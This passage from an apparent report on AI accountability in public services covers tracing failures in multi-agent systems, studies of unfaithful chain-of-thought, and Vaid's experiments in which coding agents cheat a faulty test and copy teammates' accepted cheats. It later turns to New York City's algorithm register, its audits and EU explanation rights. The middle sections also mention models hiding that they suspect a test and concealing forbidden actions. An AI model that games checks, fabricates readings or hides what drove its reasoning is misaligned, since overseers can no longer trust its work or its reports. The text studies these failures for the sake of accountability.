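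Combining methods helped somewhat. The model first named an agent from the whole log, then went through only that agent's steps. It found the right step in 12.3 percent of Magentic-One's failures, compared with 7.9 percent for the step-by-step method alone, but it processed nearly nine times as much text as the all-at-once method.

The methods did better on the collection as a whole than on single failures. All three identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, as did the experts. A city with hundreds of failed jobs could therefore use these methods to learn which agent to repair first, even if it could not tell the clinic why it had lost its water.

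### What has improved since

GPT-4o is now an old model, but stronger models did not consistently do better in 2025. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, identified the step that caused the failure more often than GPT-4o, but identified the responsible agent less often when it read the whole log. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of four measures.

Later researchers made progress with methods designed for this task. One approach is to train a model on failures in which the decisive step is marked. AgenTracer, a small open model that *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses for comparison, was trained on about 2,500 such failures. Another approach is to follow how one step depends on others, as *DeFA* (2026) does. In Mill Street, such a method could trace the order to close valve C back to the crew's report, then to the plan, and then to the choice of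 main 7.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) explicitly models how a mistake passes from step to step. Its method identified the right step more often than any other method tested on both halves of Who&When, and it remained relatively accurate on longer logs. Every method, though, was much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act several times, so a wrong step can still belong to the right agent. A program that blamed the list of 210 homes at step 4 would get credit for naming the Network agent, even though the list was accurate for the valves in question.

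The test data have improved too. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Nobody has to judge afterwards what caused such a failure, because the same job succeeded without the error. However, these runs are unlikely to contain two independent mistakes, either of which would have been enough to cause the failure, and the but-for test fails in such cases. *DeFA* notes that some of the runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

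*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several annotators' views of each failure instead of requiring a single answer. It also scores a model's explanation of why the step was wrong and what the agent should have done. A waterworks needs that explanation because an engineer who knows only that the error happened at step 2 can find it, but to know what to change, she also has to know that the agent named a main without checking the flow meters.

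### How a city's agents differ from the test teams

Most of the differences between these tests and a city's systems would make tracing harder for the city. The test jobs have a correct answer, so everyone knows that the team of agents failed. A city might not discover for weeks that an agent had sent inspectors to the wrong buildings, and it might never know the correct answer. In Who&When, the model mostly did worse at tracing failures when it didn't have the correct answer to the original question.

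Zhang and colleagues also assume that exactly one agent acts at a time. In a control room, the Dispatch agent might text residents while the Network agent is still revising its list. People also act between the agents' steps. If the crew closed valve D by mistake and reported closing B, the agents' log would be complete but would still point to the wrong cause. And if different vendors supply the agents, there may be no one who has a log of the whole job, as with the four companies in the invented street-crossing accident.

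A city has an advantage over the researchers because its agents do similar jobs every day. It could copy the logs of successful repairs, insert a known mistake into some of them, rerun the agents in a simulation and check whether its tracing software finds the mistake. This would measure the software's accuracy on the city's own agents, where it may be quite different from the published figures.

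### Does the written reasoning give the real cause?

Identifying step 2 does not explain why the Network agent chose main 7. The log records the pressure drop as the reason, but it also shows that the agent read a retired engineer's opinion just before choosing. If that opinion changed the agent's choice, the written reason is a poor guide to the cause, and recalibrating the pressure sensors would not fix the problem.

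In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this kind of influence on 12 language models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young treated the hint as the cause and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

The six kinds of hint came from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A third presented it as the answer an automatic grader would mark correct, and a fourth as the product of unauthorised access to the answer key. A fifth put the answer in what looked like the question's hidden data. The sixth added no text and moved the answer to the top of the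 list.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the model that Hangzhou introduced into its City Brain, did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

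Young's figures are higher. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time, with rates from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier figure, though much of the rise may be because Young's hints were more explicit. A model's score clearly varies between tests of this kind, so a city can't look up a single fixed figure before buying.

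Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 percent of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it was the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The last two hints are the most likely to occur in ordinary office work, where agents constantly receive opinions from people with titles, as well as notes on their own earlier decisions.

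The acknowledgment rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgment. Young's main measure used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A cruder procedure, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor's opinion. If the Network agent in the Mill Street log had written "the caller suspects main 7, and the pressure drop confirms it", the cruder procedure would have counted this as an acknowledgment. The language model might not have, because the sentence still presents the pressure drop as the deciding evidence.

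For many models, a hint also appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A city that stores only the messages its agents send to one another would lose most of these clues, so it should also keep the reasoning.

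*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without using artificial, planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes both to "Is main 7 older than main 9?" and to "Is main 9 older than main 7?" Models trained to reason at length showed the problem less, but still showed it sometimes.

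The written reason is therefore worth reading as a lead. An investigator could test it by running step 2 many times with the caller's opinion and many times without it, then comparing how often the agent names main 7. She would need many runs because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

### When the cause lies in another agent's work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made comparisons of this kind with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade them to write code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit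 correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In a waterworks, the equivalent might be an agent that must record a pressure reading before it can close a repair job. The form rejects the true reading because somebody set its limits wrongly, so the agent enters a made-up one.

Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code that had passed the tests as "accepted". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

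That comparison alone does not prove that the record caused the cheating, since some problems may have been easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore planted records and changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. That fell to 68 percent when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, a second AI agent reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

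An investigator who has only a cheating agent's submission would find the step at which it wrote the forbidden code and stop there. The experiments show that a teammate's accepted work can be a cause too, but for a single agent they give only a probability. If a fraction p₁ of agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, and p₀ cheat without seeing one, then among the agents that saw it and cheated, the share that would not otherwise have cheated is at least

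(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record, the cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The formula puts the probability that the example caused a given cheat at no less than 90 percent for GPT-4.1 and 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A manager who found a copied cheat by a GPT-4.1 agent could therefore be fairly confident that the teammate's example had caused it. For a GPT-5.6 Luna agent, she could say only that this was somewhat more likely than not, and she could not confirm it from the agent's log.

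The influence could come from an earlier job. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated, hardly more than the 32 percent. Starting each job with a fresh agent might therefore limit the influence of earlier jobs. If a city doesn't do that, it needs to keep the agent's whole history, because the log of the failed job may not contain the cause.

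Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours after the start. Cheating also depended on the problem, and on one of the two problems no agent cheated.

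Warnings worked better early on, before a cheat had been marked as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was marked as accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the waterworks, that would mean checking some of the readings against the meters before closing the jobs.

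Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so a city shouldn't assume that one company's models won't copy cheats.

The experiments cover only programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents doing real work may also behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test is checking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Vaid's percentages may therefore be a poor forecast for a city, but the method of changing one entry in a shared record and rerunning the agents would work for any job the city can simulate.

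### Reading a model's internal activity

Vaid also examined one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by looking at its activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. One pattern in them distinguished agents told that cheating was allowed from agents working alone, and Vaid set the scale so that the first group scored 1 and the second scored 0. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This fits the idea that the label acts as permission, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

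Research of this kind, called interpretability, could matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also describes a growing need to find the root causes of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find these causes, investigators often need to know what the model was responding to when it acted, as in the question about main 7.

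One tool for this translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a list of activations into a description and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both copies score better when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals, so leaving something important out of the description should lower both scores. When the tool was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model took some situations to be tests without writing that it did. The researchers confirmed this by other methods.

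If the investigator used the tool on step 2, it might produce a description that mentions the retired engineer. The investigator would then know which line to remove before rerunning the step. The rerun would still be necessary, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the choice. The description could also be partly wrong and still allow a good reconstruction, because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that inspect activations.

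A complete account of how a model reaches its outputs is further off. Smith and his co-authors explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Anthropic's team has moved away from that goal towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* discusses a more hopeful estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, that about 90 percent of the units his team examined in one open model have one main job. The commentary calls this an important advance but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. An investigator who knew what each unit responds to would still have to find out which of them led to main 7.

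All these methods need access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their tool for several popular open models, so a city that runs one of them on its own computers could try it if it had stored the exact text the agent read and the version of the model. A city that rents a closed model usually receives only text and would have to ask the vendor to examine the activations, much as the NTSB had to rely on Uber for the labels Uber's software had given Elaine Herzberg.

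## New York City's public list of algorithms and its audits

People can't ask a vendor to examine a model unless they know the city uses it. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* reports that New York City has had to publish such a list since 2020 and that critics consider it imperfect. State auditors have examined the city's oversight of AI twice, which makes it possible to judge what residents learn from the list and what it leaves out.

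### Three tests for getting on the list

The current list rests on Local Law 35, which most city documents date to 2022. AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A* reproduces the text. Every agency must report each "algorithmic tool" it used at least once in the previous calendar year. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which compiles the reports, divides the law's definition into three tests:

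1. The tool analyses data using machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or something similar.
2. It makes decisions about policies and how to carry them out, or helps staff make them.
3. Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

A tool that fails any of the three tests stays off the list, and the technology office gives agencies examples. An online form that checks whether someone qualifies for a benefit fails the first test if state law sets the criteria. A statistical study of which clients fare badly fails the second if managers only read it. A model that predicts which of an agency's vehicles will break down fails the third. A chatbot that answers residents' questions passes all three.

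These exclusions keep the list manageable, but they also leave out software that can hurt people. A programmer who enters the wrong income limit in the benefit form could turn away thousands of people, even though the form uses no machine learning. A bad breakdown forecast affects public safety if the vehicles are ambulances, but an agency following the example might not report the forecasting software.

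The law requires agencies to report each tool's name, description and purpose, the data it uses and their source, how the agency uses the results, the month when use began, and any vendor's involvement. Agencies must name the vendor "when feasible". For 2025, the technology office also asked how often staff used each tool and how much it acted on its own. Neither the law nor the office's questions cover how accurate a tool is, whether anyone has tested it for bias, or which official approved it.

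### What the 86 tools are

The list for 2025, New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), is the longest so far.

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting any |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 39 reported no tools. The list included 28 tools that agencies first used that year and 58 older ones. The previous year's list had fewer than 58 tools in total, so at least three of the older tools had been in use without appearing on it. One is the Google Translate feature on the website of the city comptroller, whose office had never reported before. That feature dates from 2014. Part of the list's growth therefore comes from better reporting rather than new tools.

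The health department reported the most tools, 17, but 13 of them help its laboratory assemble or compare genetic sequences, mostly from germs. Another 30 of the 86 tools are classed as "data transformation", which mostly means producing captions, translations, pictures and drafted text. The environmental department reported its single use of Google's Gemini, which was to make an icon for a phone app.

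By contrast, the transportation department listed only one tool, Midtown in Motion. Since 2011 it has measured congestion in central Manhattan and used the measurements to choose signal timings on the avenues between 34th and 57th Streets.

A tool can also be on the list without doing much. The health department has software that searches Yelp restaurant reviews for signs of food poisoning. The department lists its frequency of use as "Daily", but reports further down in the same entry that it has received no data for the tool since 31 January 2025. The department was right to report the tool, because a month's use is enough under the law, but the number of entries is a misleading measure of how much AI the city uses.

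### What a zero can mean

Buildings, Sanitation and the Housing Authority each reported no tools. The simplest explanation is that they have none, but the list and the audits suggest several others.

A tool may be listed under a different agency from the one that built it. The housing preservation department also reported no tools, yet it developed a model that scores apartment buildings from 0 to 100 for the risk that landlords will harass tenants. The model is listed under Social Services, whose outreach workers use it to decide which doors to knock on, so a tenant who looked under the housing department would not find it.

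People outside an agency may use AI on its behalf. According to The Forum, a local newspaper, the 2023 state audit found that the buildings department lets inspectors use AI tools to look for defects in the façades of buildings over six storeys, in addition to any required hands-on inspection. The department did not require inspectors to report whether they had used these tools. If an inspector's software missed a crack and masonry later fell, the department might not know that AI had been involved.

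Some software may also fall outside the law's definition of an algorithmic tool. A city official told the council in 2024 that not all uses of AI meet it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). Some agencies may also fail to report. According to Government Technology, the council itself says compliance has been inconsistent.

An agency that reports several tools may still have others that it doesn't report. According to City & State's guide to the 2025 list, the environmental department began using a program in 2022 that analyses residents' videos of idling vehicles and gives a recommendation on whether an offence occurred. The PDF of the list issued in March 2026 has no entry for this program, although it prints the department's entry for Microsoft Copilot twice. City & State may have used another version of the list, but a driver who received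 a summons and checked the PDF would conclude that no algorithm had been involved.

### Reading four entries

The Fire Department divides the city into small areas called atoms. For each atom, software from the vendor Deccan International ranks the other atoms by travel time, using a model calibrated on past ambulance trips. When someone calls 911 for an ambulance, the dispatch system searches the atoms in that order for a free unit.

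The entry is inconsistent about whether the time of day matters. According to one passage, the department has used a single ranking around the clock since September 2025. Another describes separate outputs for different hours and days, starting the same month. Both could be true if the vendor now calculates several rankings but the department loads only one.

The difference could matter to a patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambulance in atom A usually takes 6 minutes to reach a street but takes 11 in the morning rush, while one in atom B always takes 7. At 8.30 am, a single ranking sends the ambulance from A, while a rush-hour ranking sends the one from B, which arrives four minutes sooner. The patient's family could not tell from the entry which ranking was used that morning.

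FloodVision, supplied by the company ClearObject, uses road camera footage to estimate whether a street is flooded and how deeply. The environmental department lists it as "fully autonomous", which the technology office defines as acting on its output without any employee's involvement. But the department also describes it as one of several sources that help staff confirm where flooding is worst. That description fits the lowest level, "informative", at which staff can use or ignore the output.

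Either the "fully autonomous" label is wrong or the entry omits something the software does by itself. Twelve tools have this label, and the other eleven produce captions, translations, chatbot answers or estimates of a student's chance of getting into a school. Agencies may have taken the label to mean that nobody checks the output before others see it.

The Fire Department's entry on building inspections is much better. The department's ALARM model, built without a vendor, helps schedule inspections of about 330,000 buildings. A machine-learning model estimates the chance of a fire from past incidents, housing characteristics and complaints to 311, the city's information line. The department combines this with a measure of how likely a fire is to injure or kill someone, based partly on felony crimes nearby. Each building gets a score from 1, the highest risk, to 9, the lowest. Among buildings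 with the same score, those with more residents come first.

The last rule may matter a great deal because there are only nine scores for 330,000 buildings. An average of almost 37,000 buildings share each score, so a building's place in the queue could depend more on its number of residents than on small differences in estimated risk. The entry gives no reason for the rule. The department also states that it did not update the tool in 2025, but describes training the model every month on five years of incidents. An investigator would need the score and the model from the right month to explain why nobody inspected a building before a fire.

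The fourth entry is for facial recognition software that fire investigators use in arson cases. It compares a picture with other images and suggests possible matches, which investigators must check. The department listed the vendor's name as "Not disclosable".

| Level | Ambulance ranking | FloodVision | Fire-risk score | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Location, past response times and perhaps time of day | Road-camera footage | Sources named, including crime and 311 data | Images of suspects and from the internet |
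| Model | Type described, version missing | Output described, method missing | Two parts described, weights missing | Nothing beyond its purpose |
| Design | Nearest first by travel time | Nothing on how sure it must be to report a flood | Scoring and tie-break rule given without reasons | Nothing on how similar two faces must be |
| Authority | A department unit and a named vendor | A bureau and a named vendor | A department unit | A bureau, with the vendor withheld |

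A resident can learn from these entries that a service uses software, what kind of data the software uses, and which office to ask about it. A tenant whose building burned down would know that a score helped set the order of inspections. She would not know her building's score, which buildings came before it, or whether an inspector had skipped it for some other reason. The form has no field for individual decisions, so she would have to request the department's records to find out.

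Council Member Gale Brewer complained that New Yorkers can wait months or even years for records, the New York City Council reported in November 2025. Her bill for a central website where people can file and track records requests became Local Law 199 of 2025, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025). The website could be quite useful together with the register, because a good request has to include the name of the system, which people can look up in the register.

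### Secret vendors

The Fire Department doesn't name its facial recognition vendor, citing a confidentiality agreement with the company. Local Law 35 forbids disclosures that would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. Naming a vendor despite such an agreement wouldn't obviously do any of these, although an agency could argue that the agreement makes giving the name not "feasible".

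The city's Department of Investigation also withholds the names of its facial recognition vendors, citing confidentiality agreements. But the police department, which has far more investigations to protect, names DataWorks as its supplier. It is hard to see why naming a vendor would harm other agencies' investigations more than the police's. The environmental department has a better reason to withhold the name of its cybersecurity vendor, which might help an attacker.

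Someone wrongly identified by the software could use the product's name to look for independent tests of it, or for other people it had misidentified. Without the name, her lawyer may have to go to court just to learn which product was used.

Although the list names vendors, more than 30 of its 86 entries describe the training data as proprietary to a vendor. This secrecy hardly matters for a caption generator, but it matters more for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and can lead police to a street. The city has the most influence over these terms before it signs a contract, when it can still make disclosure a condition of the purchase.

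### The state comptroller's two audits

New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published his first audit of the city's AI governance in February 2023. It covered a sample of agencies from January 2019 to November 2022, including the police, the schools, child welfare and the buildings department. The city did not have "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Agencies had to report some of their AI tools every year but had no rules for using them.

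An auditor needs a standard to compare a system against. There were no citywide rules on accuracy or bias, so the comptroller could criticise their absence but could hardly establish whether a particular agency had done anything wrong.

In October 2023 the city published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions in seven areas, according to the Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). A follow-up audit by DiNapoli's office, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had to set requirements for approving AI tools, define acceptable uses, and create procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. In April 2026 it was still developing its process for assessing risks.

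City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had made some progress by writing definitions of AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI and setting up a steering committee. But agencies decided for themselves which tools to report, and risk assessments were consultative or voluntary. DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns about them.

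Ray Legendre, a spokesperson for the technology office, replied that the city was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest list. His reply does not answer the criticism, because a list can grow every year and still be incomplete.

Auditors could estimate this by searching independently. Suppose they went through a random sample of the city's software and found 50 tools that met the law's three tests, of which 30 were on the list. The list would then be about 60 percent complete, and the true total would be around

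86 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 143 tools.

Purchasing records would be a good place to start, but they wouldn't include free products or models that agencies build themselves. The auditors would have to look for those separately.

### The GUARD Act and its missing office

On 25 November 2025 the City Council passed three bills known together as the GUARD (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure) Act. They became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025. According to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), this was at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city government's use of algorithms.

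The City Council voted 48 to 0 for Local Law 188, which creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). Under the law, the office will analyse agencies' tools and assess the risks of new ones before agencies use them. It will also run a website where anyone can comment or ask about a specific tool, receive complaints, and take "corrective action". Local Law 193 requires the office to set basic standards for how agencies develop, buy and use AI that affects the public. Local Law 195 requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

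New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes the office as independent and states that Local Law 35 reporting will move into it. This would fill several of the gaps the comptroller identified. The office could also become a forum in Bovens's sense, a body that can question an agency about its conduct and impose consequences.

As first introduced, *Int. No. 199* (Gutiérrez, Hanif and colleagues) would have let the office analyse tools and make recommendations, but not take "corrective action". Adding that power was an improvement, but the council's summaries do not specify whether the office will be able to suspend a tool or only ask an agency to fix it. The power to suspend tools would give it far more influence.

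The first version would also have made agencies report the tools they planned to use in the following year, giving residents a chance to object before a system was in place. The existing list appears three months after the end of the year it covers, so a tool introduced in January 2025 could have been running for 14 months before the public read about it.

The technology office had opposed the original bill. Its representative, Alex Foard, warned that a new office might unintentionally dismantle the risk assessments the technology office was developing, and would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199 Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity*, 2024). The worry about overlap with the commission was reasonable. The objection about risk assessments looks weaker now, since they were still unfinished about 18 months later.

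The new office was due to be set up by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that it was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By the follow-up audit, City Hall had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans, which suggests that the office was not yet working.

Six people could probably assess the new tools. If agencies introduced 28 a year, as they reported for 2025, each person would assess about five. But the six would also have to review the existing tools, write standards for dozens of agencies, answer the public's questions and look for unreported systems. Complaints about individual decisions would take the longest, because each might require the kind of records that investigators needed in Tempe.

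In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state law that aims to make public bodies, from police forces to school districts, disclose the AI systems they use and the steps they take to prevent bias, according to Williams in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*.

### Registers in Europe

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their algorithm registers in September 2020. Both were designed to give residents the name and contact details of someone responsible for each system, and a way to send comments. New York's form records only the department, so it is less useful for identifying who has authority over a system.

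The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template first published in 2021, goes further, with fields for the senior official responsible, the supplier, the tool's role in the decision and how affected people can seek a review. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but not for local councils, which run many of the services city residents use. Nine months later, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the requirement was announced. A batch of records followed in December, possibly more because of press attention than because of the rule.

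The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and initially relied on public bodies to submit entries voluntarily. Rotterdam's register listed at most a third of the possibly risky algorithms that the city's court of audit found. Nobody has published a comparable figure for New York. Obtaining one would require someone other than the register's keeper to look for the algorithms in use, as Rotterdam's court of audit did.

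### Do registers reassure more than they inform?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in a 2020 article. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who study technology and government, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such registers encourage "ethics theater". They argued that a register of a limited number of systems helps make AI look normal by separating it from its political context, such as the harm that automated welfare systems have done.

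Some of New York's list fits this description. A reader who goes through dozens of pages on captions, social media posts and genetic sequencing may well conclude that the city's AI is harmless. The facial recognition entry has the same tone and gives less detail than many of the others. Amsterdam ended its welfare model Smart Check because of the results of a pilot, not because of the model's entry in the register.

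There is also little evidence that many residents use these lists. In the summer of 2025, New York's technology office held four sessions about its list in Queens libraries. Each drew 10 to 30 people, for a total of at most 120 in a city of more than eight million.

But those few people's comments led the technology office to ask agencies for more detail about data and vendors and to add the questions about frequency and autonomy. Without the autonomy question, nobody outside the environmental department could have noticed that its description of FloodVision does not match the system's label. A register can be useful even with a small audience if some of its readers are journalists, lawyers or auditors who know what to do with it. Good registers would have saved the reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model some of their many requests for information.

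The critics' case is strongest where a list has no entry. Readers learn something true from the fire-risk score's entry on New York's list, even if it is not enough to explain an inspection, but they learn very little from a zero beside the Housing Authority and may feel reassured anyway. The city could reduce that risk with little effort by having each agency publish the tools it considered reporting but left out, along with the reporting criterion each one failed to meet. The housing department's entry could then refer to the tenant harassment model listed under Social Services, and an agency with no tools to report would at least have to state that it had looked.

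## Legal rights to an explanation in the European Union, France and Canada

A resident can learn from a register that her city uses a scoring model, but not why the model gave her an unfavourable score. The European Union, France and Canada require public bodies, in some cases, to explain a decision to the person it affects. Two hypothetical decisions illustrate what these rules cover.

A city refuses a woman housing benefit because a model forecasts that she will earn €24,000 a year, above the limit of €18,000. The model bases its forecast on her latest monthly payslip, which shows €2,000. That amount includes €600 of back pay, and she normally earns €1,400 a month, or €16,800 a year.

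The same city uses a machine-learning controller to retime the traffic lights in her district. Drivers on the main road get through faster, but pedestrians wait 40 seconds longer to cross it, and the city sends no one a letter about the change.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes automated decisions about them. According to AlgoSoc, lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by ruling that it does.

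The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from saying more. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency, in a decision that became final. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

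CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert said it would include the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

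The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

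That would help the woman who was refused housing benefit. If the forecast is roughly twelve times the payslip, the city could tell her that she would have qualified with a payslip of €1,500 or less. She would then see that the model had used an unusual month. From feature attribution, she might learn only that the payslip contributed most to the forecast, not how low it had to be for her to qualify.

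The CJEU also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled out this approach because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

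This division of labour makes sense, but it leaves CK dependent on others, because she can understand a counterfactual without the formula but cannot check it. The agency's first account of her score appears to have been wrong, and she could tell only because the good score was inconsistent with the refusal. A plausible false explanation would be much harder to detect. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need, so they could test an explanation by running the model on altered data. However, they would first need a reason to suspect that the explanation was wrong.

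The right is also limited mainly to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might hope to avoid it by having a clerk sign each decision, but an earlier judgment made this harder. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A city whose officials almost always follow a benefit model would probably be in the same position. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but its proposals were not yet law when the law firm White & Case reviewed them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

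CK had a regulator's order and a final court ruling in her favour, but more than five years after the ruling she was still trying to get her explanation. We cannot tell from one dispute how often organisations obey the rule, but welfare recipients in Rotterdam, whom the GDPR also protected, had no way to find out what part the city's algorithm had played in their invitations.

### Records under the AI Act

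The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits and services. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it would even include software that invites people to a medical screening if the software also evaluates their eligibility. The housing benefit model would therefore almost certainly count.

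The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Providers must build high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout the system's lifetime, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough for a prompt appeal, but if a woman discovers the mistake about her payslip a year later, the log may be gone unless another law required the city to keep it.

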